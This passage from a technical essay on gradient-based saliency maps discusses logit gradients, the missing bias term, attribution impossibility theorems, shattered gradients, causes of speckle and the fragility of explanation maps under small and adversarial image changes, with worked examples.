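This is the probability-weighted average of the difference maps between class $c$ and each class. Adding $\nabla g$ to every gradient does not change these differences. For class A at $(2,1)$, the average is about $(0.27, 0.81)$, which is roughly $0.27$ times $(1,3)$.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports starting the backward pass after the softmax. The paper reimplements an earlier method that does this, corrects parts of it and extends it to another type of image classifier. It finds that the method helps explain why an image belongs to one class rather than the others, which is usually what people want to know.

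Both remedies have drawbacks. A logit difference requires someone to choose the rival class. The log-probability avoids that choice, but it isn't piecewise linear, so its gradient is exact only as a slope at one point. That gradient also shrinks towards zero when the network is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training may then dominate what remains. For a ReLU network, the logit difference seems the better choice when there is an obvious rival, since the shared term doesn't affect it and it is still exactly linear in each region.

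Srinivas and Fleuret add that even the gradient of the log-probability can change greatly while the log-probability itself barely changes. Adding a fast, shallow wave $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ changes the value by at most $\epsilon$ but the slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10. This is a different kind of problem, because the classifiers with and without the wave respond differently to tiny changes in the input, and their gradients correctly measure the difference.

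Training doesn't constrain the shared term, so it is strange that the logit maps of ordinary networks show anything recognisable. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a network's logits also form an implicit model of the images themselves. If $\exp(S_c)$ is proportional to the joint probability of the image and the class, and all classes are equally common, then the logit's gradient shows which small changes would make the image more typical of class $c$. The shared term affects how typical the image is overall without changing which class is most likely. On this view, a map that outlines a dog may reflect what dogs look like rather than what distinguishes them from wolves. This hypothesis about trained networks isn't part of the proof, but it led Srinivas and Fleuret to advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

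### The missing bias

Within a region, the network's function has $D$ weights and one bias, but a map has only $D$ values. People often try to turn the gradient into a list of contributions by multiplying each weight by its input. At $(2,1)$, where the weights are $(1,3)$, the products are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, but the score is 3 because the local bias is −2.

A map without the bias can't show how high a score is. Subtracting 100 from the constant in a class's logit may stop the network from ever choosing that class, but the class's logit map stays the same for every image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* makes the same point with a small network whose gradient stays the same after any change to the output bias, or a small enough change to the hidden unit's bias.

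The products also depend on how we encode the input. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs in the worked network, so that $(2,1)$ becomes $(1,0)$, and change the first unit's bias from −1 to +1 to compensate. The score is still 3 and the weights are still $(1,3)$, but the products change from $(2,3)$ to $(1,0)$, so the input that had the larger product now has a product of zero.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this on handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network with the same weights for values from −1 to 0, adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and their gradient maps were identical, but their maps of gradient times input differed. By shifting the digits by an image of checkered boxes instead, they could make the boxes appear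 in the explanation of a digit. These shifts don't affect the gradient itself because it depends on how the score changes, not on where zero lies on the pixel scale.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that the trouble goes beyond this one method. It considers two properties that a map might have:

- **Weak dependence:** within one linear region, the map depends only on the local weights and bias, so every input in the region gets the same map.
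- **Completeness:** one can recover the score from the map and the input. (This is looser than requiring the values to add up to the score.)

No map with one value per input can have both properties for every piecewise linear function. With weak dependence, the map turns the $D+1$ numbers in the weights and bias into $D$ numbers. If it varies continuously with the weights and bias, two different pairs of weights and bias must lead to the same map. Continuity is needed because one could otherwise pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. If the map is also complete, the two linear functions must give the same score at every input in the region. But linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same weights and bias, so the two pairs can't be different.

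The gradient satisfies weak dependence but not completeness. Gradient times input doesn't satisfy weak dependence, and its products add up to the score only if the local bias is zero. The products are $(2,3)$ at $(2,1)$ and $(4,3)$ at $(4,1)$, so the first input ranks above the second only at $(4,1)$, although both points are in the same region and share the same linear function. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image, are complete but can also rank the inputs differently within a region.

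The paper's remedy is to give values to the biases as well. For a ReLU network with inputs $x$ and biases $b_1, \dots, b_F$,

$$s = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial b_j}.$$

Druc and colleagues' second way of finding the local bias adds up the terms on the right, which the full-gradient keeps separate. At $(2,1)$, the input terms 2 and 3 and the bias term −2 add up to 3. The full-gradient consists of the $D$ local weights and the $F$ bias terms, so it has enough numbers to satisfy both properties. In a network without biases, the second sum is zero and gradient times input is complete.

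The accounting works, but it doesn't give a person a simpler picture. Each bias belongs to a unit inside the network, not to a pixel. In convolutional layers, each bias applies at every position, so its terms form their own map. A method called FullGrad takes the absolute values of all these maps and of the map of gradient times input, rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. The sum has one value per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it too, and the FullGrad paper calls it approximate. The paper also reports that the constants from batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases, so leaving them out would be a mistake.

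Writing the local bias next to the map is enough for many purposes. The bias also cancels when we compare the network's outputs at two inputs in the same region, such as $(2,1)$ and $(1.7,1.3)$.

### Flat regions and larger changes

Comparing inputs in different regions is harder. Consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $x$ for $x \le 1$ and 1 for $x > 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $f$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$. Researchers call this saturation, and many consider it a failure of the gradient.

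The gradient is correct about small changes. If $x$ starts at 2, it can fall by up to 1 or rise by any amount without changing $f$. But the gradient doesn't explain why $f$ is higher at 2 than at 0. The full-gradient doesn't really explain this either, because it assigns the whole score to the constant 1 outside the ReLU and nothing to the input.

Something similar can happen in photographs. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* gives the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable with any single pixel missing but much less so without a wheel. Every pixel of the wheel could then have a small gradient even though the wheel as a whole matters a great deal.

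One can instead explain the change from a reference input. With a reference of 0, the total to explain is 1, and with a reference of 1.5, it is 0. Both comparisons are correct, so readers can interpret such a map only if they know which reference it uses.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that using certain attribution methods to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the values add up to the change from a reference, and linear means that the values for a sum of two functions are the sums of the values for each. Completeness seems to solve the problem of saturation, but combining it with linearity leads to this limitation. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, which averages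 the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the other inputs. The theorems hold for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks.

Three functions of a single input show why. All three equal 0 at the reference, $x = 0$, and 1 at $x = 2$.

| Function | Complete attribution to $x$ | Slope at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
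| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | −1 |

With one input, completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in each case, so a person can't tell from it whether a small increase in $x$ would raise $f$, lower it or have no effect. With many inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, which is why the theorems also assume linearity.

The theorems don't count against the gradient as a report on small changes, because the gradient isn't complete. For the first function, it gives 0 where completeness requires 1, which is why it can distinguish the three functions. But this doesn't make it a good guide to larger changes. All three functions rise by 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the slope correctly predicts this only for $x/2$.

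The theorems concern only attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would seem to cover the gradient too. The theorems also prove only what can happen, so they don't show that these methods mislead people about every trained network.

Some questions can be answered without an attribution method. To find out whether the score would fall without the wheel, one can remove the wheel and rerun the network, although one must still choose what to put in its place.

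### A rule or a case

Fong and Vedaldi's objection about weighted sums applies in full to a linear classifier that detects snow by adding the brightness of every pixel. Its gradient map would be the same uniform grey for a photograph of a glacier and one of a coal mine. The map correctly describes the classifier's rule but contains no information about either photograph.

Fong and Vedaldi trace the problem to the changes that a gradient considers. It covers small changes in any direction, and in a linear classifier the effect of a change doesn't depend on the image it starts from. They argue that to find out what mattered in a particular image, one should study the effect of deleting parts of it. If $m$ is a list of multipliers, one per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, then the derivative of the score with respect to $m_i$, at the point where every multiplier is 1, is

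$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial m_i} f(m \odot x)\right|_{m=1} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. This is gradient times input again, now with a clear purpose. For a linear classifier, it is exactly how much the score falls when one sets pixel $i$ to zero. In the snow example, the map would be bright for the glacier and dark for the coal mine.

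In a ReLU network, this holds only if the point stays in the same region after the deletion. The products at $(2,1)$ are 2 and 3. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score by 3, from 3 to 0, which matches its product. Setting $x_1$ to zero should lower the score by 2, to 1, but it stays at 3 because the second unit switches off and the third switches on.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore go beyond the derivative and search for the smallest area whose deletion makes the class score drop sharply. The search usually takes 300 steps, with a new gradient computed at each step. They delete an area by replacing it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of itself. The search can exploit quirks of the network instead of removing evidence. For example, one search added swirls along the rim of a cup, after which the network no longer recognised it. To prevent this, they favour smooth masks that still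 work when shifted by a few pixels. The result concerns a particular image, but it depends on how they delete areas and which masks they allow.

The objection matters less if one reads the map as a description of the rule. Someone who wants to know which small changes would raise the score needs the weights, whatever the image contains. Even then, a large weight doesn't mean that an input carries information about the class, because the model may use that input only to cancel noise in another. In a ReLU network, the weights also differ between regions of input space. Smaller regions make the map more specific to one image, but it then covers fewer changes.

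### Smooth activations, normalisation and attention

In a ReLU network, the local weights describe both how the network computes the score and how the score responds to small changes to the input. In many newer networks, no single set of weights does both.

Take the Swish activation function, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. It multiplies its input by the factor $\sigma(x)$, which, unlike a ReLU's 0 or 1, changes whenever the input does, so the derivative has an extra term:

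$$\frac{d}{dx}\,x\,\sigma(x) = \sigma(x) + x\,\sigma'(x).$$

At $x = 1$, the factor is 0.731 and the derivative is 0.928. Multiplying the input by the factor gives the correct output, 0.731, while multiplying it by the derivative gives 0.928. If $x$ rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The derivative gives a close estimate of this change, $0.1 \times 0.928 \approx 0.093$, while the factor gives only $0.1 \times 0.731 \approx 0.073$. GELU, another smooth activation function, has the same structure with a different factor.

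Normalisation layers widen the gap. The type used in many language models divides a list of numbers by its overall size. If we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, doubling the input doesn't change the output. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore zero, so multiplying the matrix of derivatives by the input gives zero instead of the layer's output. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of information from different positions in the text, with weights that also depend on the text. Its derivative includes the effect of changing those weights, which is not part of the average at the current input.

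Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, tested whether a language model's output can still be written as a matrix times its input. The input is the list of embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of the text, and the output is the embedding from which the model predicts the next piece. Golden held the activation factors, the normalisation sizes and the attention weights at their values for one text and differentiated only what remained. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number, and he calls this one a detached Jacobian. Many of these models have no biases, so for them the detached Jacobian times the input should equal the output.

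Golden checked this on the text "The bridge out of Marin is the" with two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The relative error, which is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output, was about $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. The equality follows from the algebra, so errors this small are expected from rounding. The test is good evidence that his program holds the right quantities fixed, but it can't show how the models behave on other text.

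Reproducing one output is a weak requirement. For any function with output $y$ at a non-zero input $x$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ maps $x$ to exactly $y$ but contains no information about how the function computed $y$. Golden's matrix does contain such information, because it comes from the model's own weights. However, the quantities he holds fixed would change if the input moved, and the matrix leaves out the effect of those changes. Golden acknowledges that the matrix is nearly exact only at the input where he computed it and would be extremely different a short distance away. "Locally linear" in his title therefore means something weaker than it does for a ReLU network, where the same weights apply throughout a region.

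The matrix may still help explain how a model reached one output. When Golden translated the matrix's strongest components into words, several related to the text or the prediction, such as "bridge" and "most". In a pilot test, he computed the matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and applied it to other texts. Llama 3.1 then completed a sentence about visiting Arizona with a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". These are single examples, and a matrix that can steer a model towards a topic doesn't necessarily explain the model's original answer.

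Golden suggests that nearby inputs matter less for language models, because text uses only a fixed set of embeddings. But people also want to know how the output would change if one word were different, and the matrix for the original sentence can't be relied on to predict that, because replacing a word moves its embedding by a finite distance and changes the attention weights.

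## Measurements on trained networks: small regions and dense, unstable gradients

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to find out how large linear regions are in practice. The networks took the 784 pixel values of a digit as input and classified 95% to 98% of the test digits correctly.

### How small the regions are

Hanin and Rolnick calculated the distance from 10,000 input points to the nearest boundary, using the units' pre-activations and gradients. They drew the points at random to match the mean and variance of the training digits, and got similar results with real digits. For a network with $N$ ReLU units, the average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. For 192 units, that is between about 0.002 and 0.008.

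If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, one shade is about 0.004, so changing one pixel by one shade moves the input by about the distance to the nearest boundary. This will rarely cross the boundary, because the step would have to point almost straight at it. In 784 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically moves the input towards or away from a given boundary by only about 1/28 (1/√784) of the step's length. If every pixel moves up or down by one shade at random, the input moves 0.11 and typically ends up about 0.004 closer to or further from a given boundary. That could be enough to leave the region, even though nobody would see the difference.

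Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions along straight lines through the origin and a training digit. The count was close to the number of units, $N$, before training and stayed within a small factor of $N$ for all 20 passes through the training data. In their paper on activation patterns, they counted about $N^2/2$ regions on planes through the origin and two training digits, which would be about 1,800 for a network with 60 units.

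These counts are tiny compared with what is theoretically possible. Sixty units have $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, conceivable on/off patterns. One construction uses $3n+4$ units to produce a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, so 64 units could divide a line into more than a million pieces. But Hanin and Rolnick show that adding a little random noise to the construction's weights and biases removes most of the teeth. A unit creates many regions along a line only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times, which requires either very large gradients or precisely coordinated weights. Training seems to produce neither, even when the network is memorising random data.

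The number of regions is small only along lines and planes through input space. A single hidden layer with 192 units and 784 inputs will almost always have all $2^{192}$ activation patterns somewhere in its input space, because each unit's hyperplane can be crossed independently of the others. Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound for the whole space is also $2^N$ when the number of units, $N$, is no larger than the number of inputs. Exact counts are feasible only for very small networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports them for trained MNIST networks with 22 units in two hidden layers, using a machine with 40 processors.

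The regions also change size during training. The average distance to the boundary first increases and then decreases, a pattern that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports for samples of MNIST digits. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that networks may learn general patterns first, which would enlarge the regions, and memorise individual examples later, which would shrink them.

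These numbers may not hold for the networks that classify photographs. VGG-16, a common image classifier, has more than 13 million ReLU units, so the $1/N$ rule would put the nearest boundary about $10^{-7}$ away. But Hanin and Rolnick measured only small, fully connected networks, and their theorem on activation patterns excludes networks that reuse weights, as convolutional layers do. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) covers convolutional networks but studies the largest number of regions that any choice of weights could produce, which doesn't determine how far a photograph is from the nearest boundary in a trained network.

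Small regions also don't mean that the gradient changes quickly. Crossing one boundary usually switches one unit, which adds or removes only the paths through that unit. In a large network, the local weights on the two sides could be almost identical. How quickly the gradient changes therefore has to be measured separately from the distance to the boundary, which is how far the exact guarantee extends.

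### Gradient shattering

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how quickly the gradient changes with the input in networks with one input and one output. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units with random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs from −2 to 2 and plotted the values in order.

With one hidden layer, the plot resembled brown noise, a random walk in which each value is close to the one before. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which knowing one value doesn't help predict the next. A 50-layer network with residual connections and batch normalisation fell in between.

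The sum over paths explains why depth has this effect. Suppose that each of two inputs switches on half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both. With $N$ units in each of $L$ layers there are $N^L$ paths. If the weights are random with mean zero and variance $2/N$, the product of the weights along a path has variance $(2/N)^L$, and the products for different paths are uncorrelated. The variance of the gradient at one input and the covariance between the gradients at both inputs are therefore

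$$N^L \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^L \left(\tfrac{2}{N}\right)^L = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad N^L \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^L \left(\tfrac{2}{N}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

The correlation halves with every layer because the two inputs share fewer active paths, and it is about 0.001 after ten layers. Residual connections alone slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$ after $L$ layers. Adding batch normalisation slows it much further, to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$, and scaling down each layer's contribution raises the correlation more. For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 without this scaling and 0.7 with it.

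Their analysis applies only to untrained networks. They expect training to reduce shattering, and they describe the effect of shattering on training as an open problem. They also compare gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle in a gradient map is variation between pixels at the same input. Their main experiment uses a single input number, so it produces no gradient map.

Researchers sometimes treat shattering and visual noise as the same thing. For example, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) attributes the visual noise in gradient maps to shattering. Shattering would explain why the maps of two similar images differ, but each map could still be smooth. Conversely, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient cannot shatter, but its weights can still look like static when drawn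 as an image.

### A score spread over 150,528 numbers

A gradient map would be easier to read if a few pixels accounted for most of the score's response. In a hypothetical classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 input numbers. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern. The table shows how the score changes when input numbers change by one shade, or 1/255.

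| Change to the photograph | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| One input number | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 input numbers, each in the direction that raises the score | 0.04 |
| All input numbers, in random directions | typically about 0.015, up or down |
| All input numbers, each in the direction that raises the score | 5.9 |

Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while coordinated changes add up in full. That square root is 388 here. If one class's logit rises by 5.9 and a rival's stays the same, the odds of the first class against the rival are multiplied by more than 360. An invisible change could therefore reverse the classifier's answer, even though no single input has a noticeable effect.

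No short list of pixels can explain this behaviour. All the weights have the same size, so any 1,000 input numbers would account for only 0.7% of the total response. An accurate map of the absolute gradient would be uniformly grey, and an accurate signed map would look like static.

If 1,000 of the weights were ±1.5 and the rest were zero, the total response would be about the same, but a list of 1,000 input numbers would explain all of it. Trained networks are somewhere between these extremes. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, so real maps are less even than the invented one. The share of the total absolute gradient in the top 1,000 pixels would be a simple measure of how dense a map is, and it would be worth printing next to the map.

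### Rival explanations of the speckle

The invented weights were speckled by design, so the example doesn't explain why trained networks have speckled maps. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, collected three explanations from earlier papers and added a fourth. They complained that researchers had not rigorously tested the earlier explanations, yet had built new methods on them.

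One explanation is that the scattered pixels matter to the network. Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values and trained a network on the altered images. The patch contained no information about the class, and accuracy on the test images hardly changed. But the gradient maps were not zero on the patch, so Kim and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can highlight pixels that don't matter to the network.

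That conclusion depends on how one interprets the map. A non-zero derivative on the patch means that changing the patch would change the score, which is true of the trained network because it had not learned to ignore the patch completely. The experiment shows that a bright pixel need not carry information about the class, but it doesn't show that the map misrepresents what the network computes. Kim and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't prove that all of the noise comes from irrelevant features.

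Another explanation for speckled maps is that the gradient jumps at region boundaries. If the weights in neighbouring regions differ in their details, the map at one image contains details that hold only for that image. One can test this by changing the image slightly, redrawing the map and checking which parts stay the same. Even if the details change, the jumps can't be the whole explanation, because a linear classifier has no region boundaries and can still have a speckled map.

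Saturation, the third candidate, can make an important object look dark because small changes to the image barely change the score. Saturation alone doesn't brighten the background, but most maps are scaled to their own maximum, so weak background gradients become more visible when the gradient on the object shrinks. If saturation were the main cause, methods that measure the change in score from a reference image should give much cleaner maps.

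Kim and colleagues' own explanation is that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. Any feature with a positive pre-activation passes through the ReLU, whether or not it helps with classification, and the gradient can then flow back through it to the pixels. To test this, they marked the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten for each class. They then erased activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or on the background, and tracked the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Erasing object activations reduced the gap more. Yet the network's intermediate layers seemed to pass on background features about as often as object features.

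They also looked at the gradient layer by layer in Inception v4, a much larger network. Gradients in irrelevant areas could be fairly small near the output, but they grew through repeated multiplication on the way back to the pixels.

The erasing experiment is good evidence that the background matters less than the object, but Kim and colleagues judged by eye how often irrelevant features pass through the network and left a count to future work. Their explanation accounts for bright backgrounds better than for speckle. If irrelevant features passed through evenly, the background of the map would be a smooth grey, so something else must make neighbouring pixels differ.

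### Pooling and striding

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) found a source of these differences in the network's architecture. They used the Fourier transform to break each map into waves: narrow, high-frequency waves make up fine speckle, and wide, low-frequency waves make up broad patches. On average over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that alter parts of the image and rerun the network.

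Max-pooling contributes to this because its backward pass sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each group and nothing to the others. If a group of four values receives a gradient of 4, max-pooling passes back 4, 0, 0 and 0, while average pooling passes back 1 to each. Across an image, max-pooling produces something like a checkerboard.

Striding, in which a convolutional filter moves more than one position at a time, has a similar effect. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. Even if all its weights are equal, the gradient will alternate between strong and weak from one pixel to the next.

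Muzellec and colleagues tracked the frequencies through ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and saw the high frequencies increase sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so at least part of the speckle exists before training. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the frequencies clearly diverged from those of the original network. They found a similar pattern in VGG16. This is stronger evidence than the other explanations have, because they changed the suspected cause and saw the speckle change.

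The gradient is correct, even though its high frequencies have been called artifacts. A value that isn't the largest in its max-pooling group has no effect on the output until it grows enough to become the largest, so the gradient with respect to that value is correctly zero.

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's high frequencies carry information by using the gradient to predict how the output would respond to changes in the image. Removing the high frequencies barely changed the prediction error, while gradients made of zeros, shuffled values or random noise gave larger errors. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

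This can't be true of every change. As long as no unit switches, the full gradient of a ReLU network predicts the logit exactly, so removing part of it can't improve the prediction. The result must therefore depend on changes that were large enough to leave the region or that had little fine detail. Within the region, a filtered gradient is still exact for changes with no detail finer than the filter keeps, because waves of different frequencies have a dot product of zero. It no longer describes the effect of changing a single pixel.

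Their method, FORGrad, applies such a filter before drawing the map. They choose a separate cut-off frequency for each network and type of map. In one example, the best cut-off was 10 waves across the image, so the narrowest remaining wave was 22 pixels wide.

They judged the maps by three scores. For the first, which they call faithfulness, they add the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image, then remove them from the full image, and compare the class probabilities. The second, μFidelity, measures whether the values in the map match the drop in the class score when random sets of pixels are replaced. The third measures how much adding noise to the image changes the map, so a lower score is better. The table gives the results for ResNet50 before and after filtering.

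| Map | Faithfulness | μFidelity | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

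Filtering improved the plain gradient's faithfulness score more than switching to integrated gradients did, and it also improved the score of integrated gradients. This suggests that saturation is not the main problem, at least by this measure. Computing filtered gradient maps for 100 images took 0.89 seconds, compared with 626 seconds for RISE, which reruns the network on many altered images and had the highest faithfulness score, 0.41.

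These scores are weaker evidence than the pooling experiment. Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the faithfulness score, although they used different images from the test images. The μFidelity score barely changed, which they explain by showing that it favours high frequencies even in random maps. But the faithfulness score may have the opposite bias, because removing a connected patch probably damages an object more than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

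Filtering also had less effect on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier built from attention layers, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect that something different happens in that model. Pooling and striding are a well-supported cause of speckle in convolutional networks, but noisy maps probably have other causes too.

### Small image changes and different maps

Several experiments have measured how much a map changes when the image is altered slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 photographs that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly. In the simplest test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for the gradient and two other methods. Two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their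 top 1,000 pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues observed that the noise left the general shape of the maps mostly intact but altered small pockets within them. This fits Muzellec and colleagues' finding that the coarse patterns in a gradient map are more useful than the fine detail. It also supports the explanation based on jumps in the gradient, since many pixels rank near the top only for one exact version of the image.

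Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. Ghorbani and colleagues searched in up to 300 small steps for the image change that would most alter the map, while keeping the label the same and the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. In one case, they moved the bright area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The network still recognised the truck, and its confidence did not change significantly in these attacks.

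Searching for such an alteration requires knowing how the gradient itself changes, and inside a linear region it doesn't change at all. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with a smooth activation function, the softplus, and then checked the result on the original ReLU network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used the same trick to make a map match a target of their choice. They minimised

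$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $h$ the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output the same. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" altered 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods so that VGG-16 would produce the explanation map of a different photograph. An altered picture of a dog, for example, produced the map of a cat. All the classifications stayed the same, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. Another map was made to display a written statement that it had been manipulated. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

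Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

The two-input network from the earlier proof has such a kink. Its score is 4 at both $(1.52, 1.493)$ and $(1.48, 1.496)$, which are 0.04 apart, but its gradient is $(1, 3)$ at the first point and $(-1, 5)$ at the second. The gradients would differ by just as much at two much closer points on opposite sides of the same boundary.

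For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the gradient's direction can turn between two points on the surface. The bound is proportional to the distance between the points along the surface and to $\beta$, which controls how sharp the softplus is. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no finite bound for the ReLU network itself. But it suggests that smoother activations should give more stable maps.

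Ghorbani and colleagues emphasise the number of inputs instead. They consider a score $q(w \cdot x)$, where $q$ is a curved function of a single weighted sum, and change each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight. Relative to its original size, each entry of the gradient changes by about

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the same adding-up of tiny effects as in the classifier with 150,528 weights, where $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is 5.9 for a change of one shade. In line with the argument, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the small CIFAR-10 images were more robust than large photographs, although they also used a different network for them.

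The formula shows how a small alteration can have a large effect inside a network, but it doesn't explain how the bright area moves from a truck to a cloud. In the formula, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so a map scaled to its own maximum would look the same. For the ranking of the pixels to change, the network needs several units with different weights, so that an alteration can strengthen some and weaken others.

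Essafouri and colleagues describe how noise can move the bright areas by changing which value is largest in a max-pooling group, which sends the gradient to a different position. Noise can also switch on units that were off. A unit with a pre-activation of −0.5 is off, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that value will turn it on 31% of the time. In a weather model that predicted rain around Paris, noise in one input variable caused an error of only about 1% in the prediction but visibly changed the gradient map, moving bright areas to nearby locations instead of just making them brighter or dimmer.

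The gradient at the noisy input correctly includes the paths through these newly active units, because the units are on at that input. Essafouri and colleagues call these paths incorrect, which is true only if the map is supposed to describe the original input or the weather itself.

### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues draw the same distinction. They point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the alteration, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. For the gradient, this follows from the proof, so if an invisible alteration completely changes the map, the network's response to tiny changes has changed just as much.

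This defence covers only claims about tiny changes to one exact image. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to biopsy tissue that a network has classified as malignant. The doctor needs the marked area to stay the same in an almost identical image, which the gradient does not guarantee. Sarpong and Commey count this kind of manipulation among the failures that often come from mathematical choices users rarely see. Here, that choice is the size of the neighbourhood the map describes.

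Ghorbani and colleagues differentiated the logit, whose gradient includes any component shared by the logits of all classes. That component doesn't affect which class the network chooses, so part of the change in a map may be unrelated to the network's answer. Repeating their experiment with the difference between two logits would show how much of the instability affects the choice between classes.

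The deliberate attacks show what someone can do to a map by searching for an alteration, which matters if anyone has a reason to mislead its reader. For ordinary use, the random-noise test is more relevant and is easy to repeat on any image. One adds a little noise, checks that the scores have barely changed and redraws the map. If the ranking of individual pixels changes but the broad pattern remains, the reader shouldn't base any conclusion about that neighbourhood on individual pixels.

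## Tests with known informative features

When Kim and colleagues pasted random patches into their training images, the gradient on the patches was nonzero because the network had not fully learned to ignore them. But it can also be useful for a model to give weight to an input that carries no information about the class, as an example with just two inputs can show.

### An uninformative input with a large weight

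Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from this example:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

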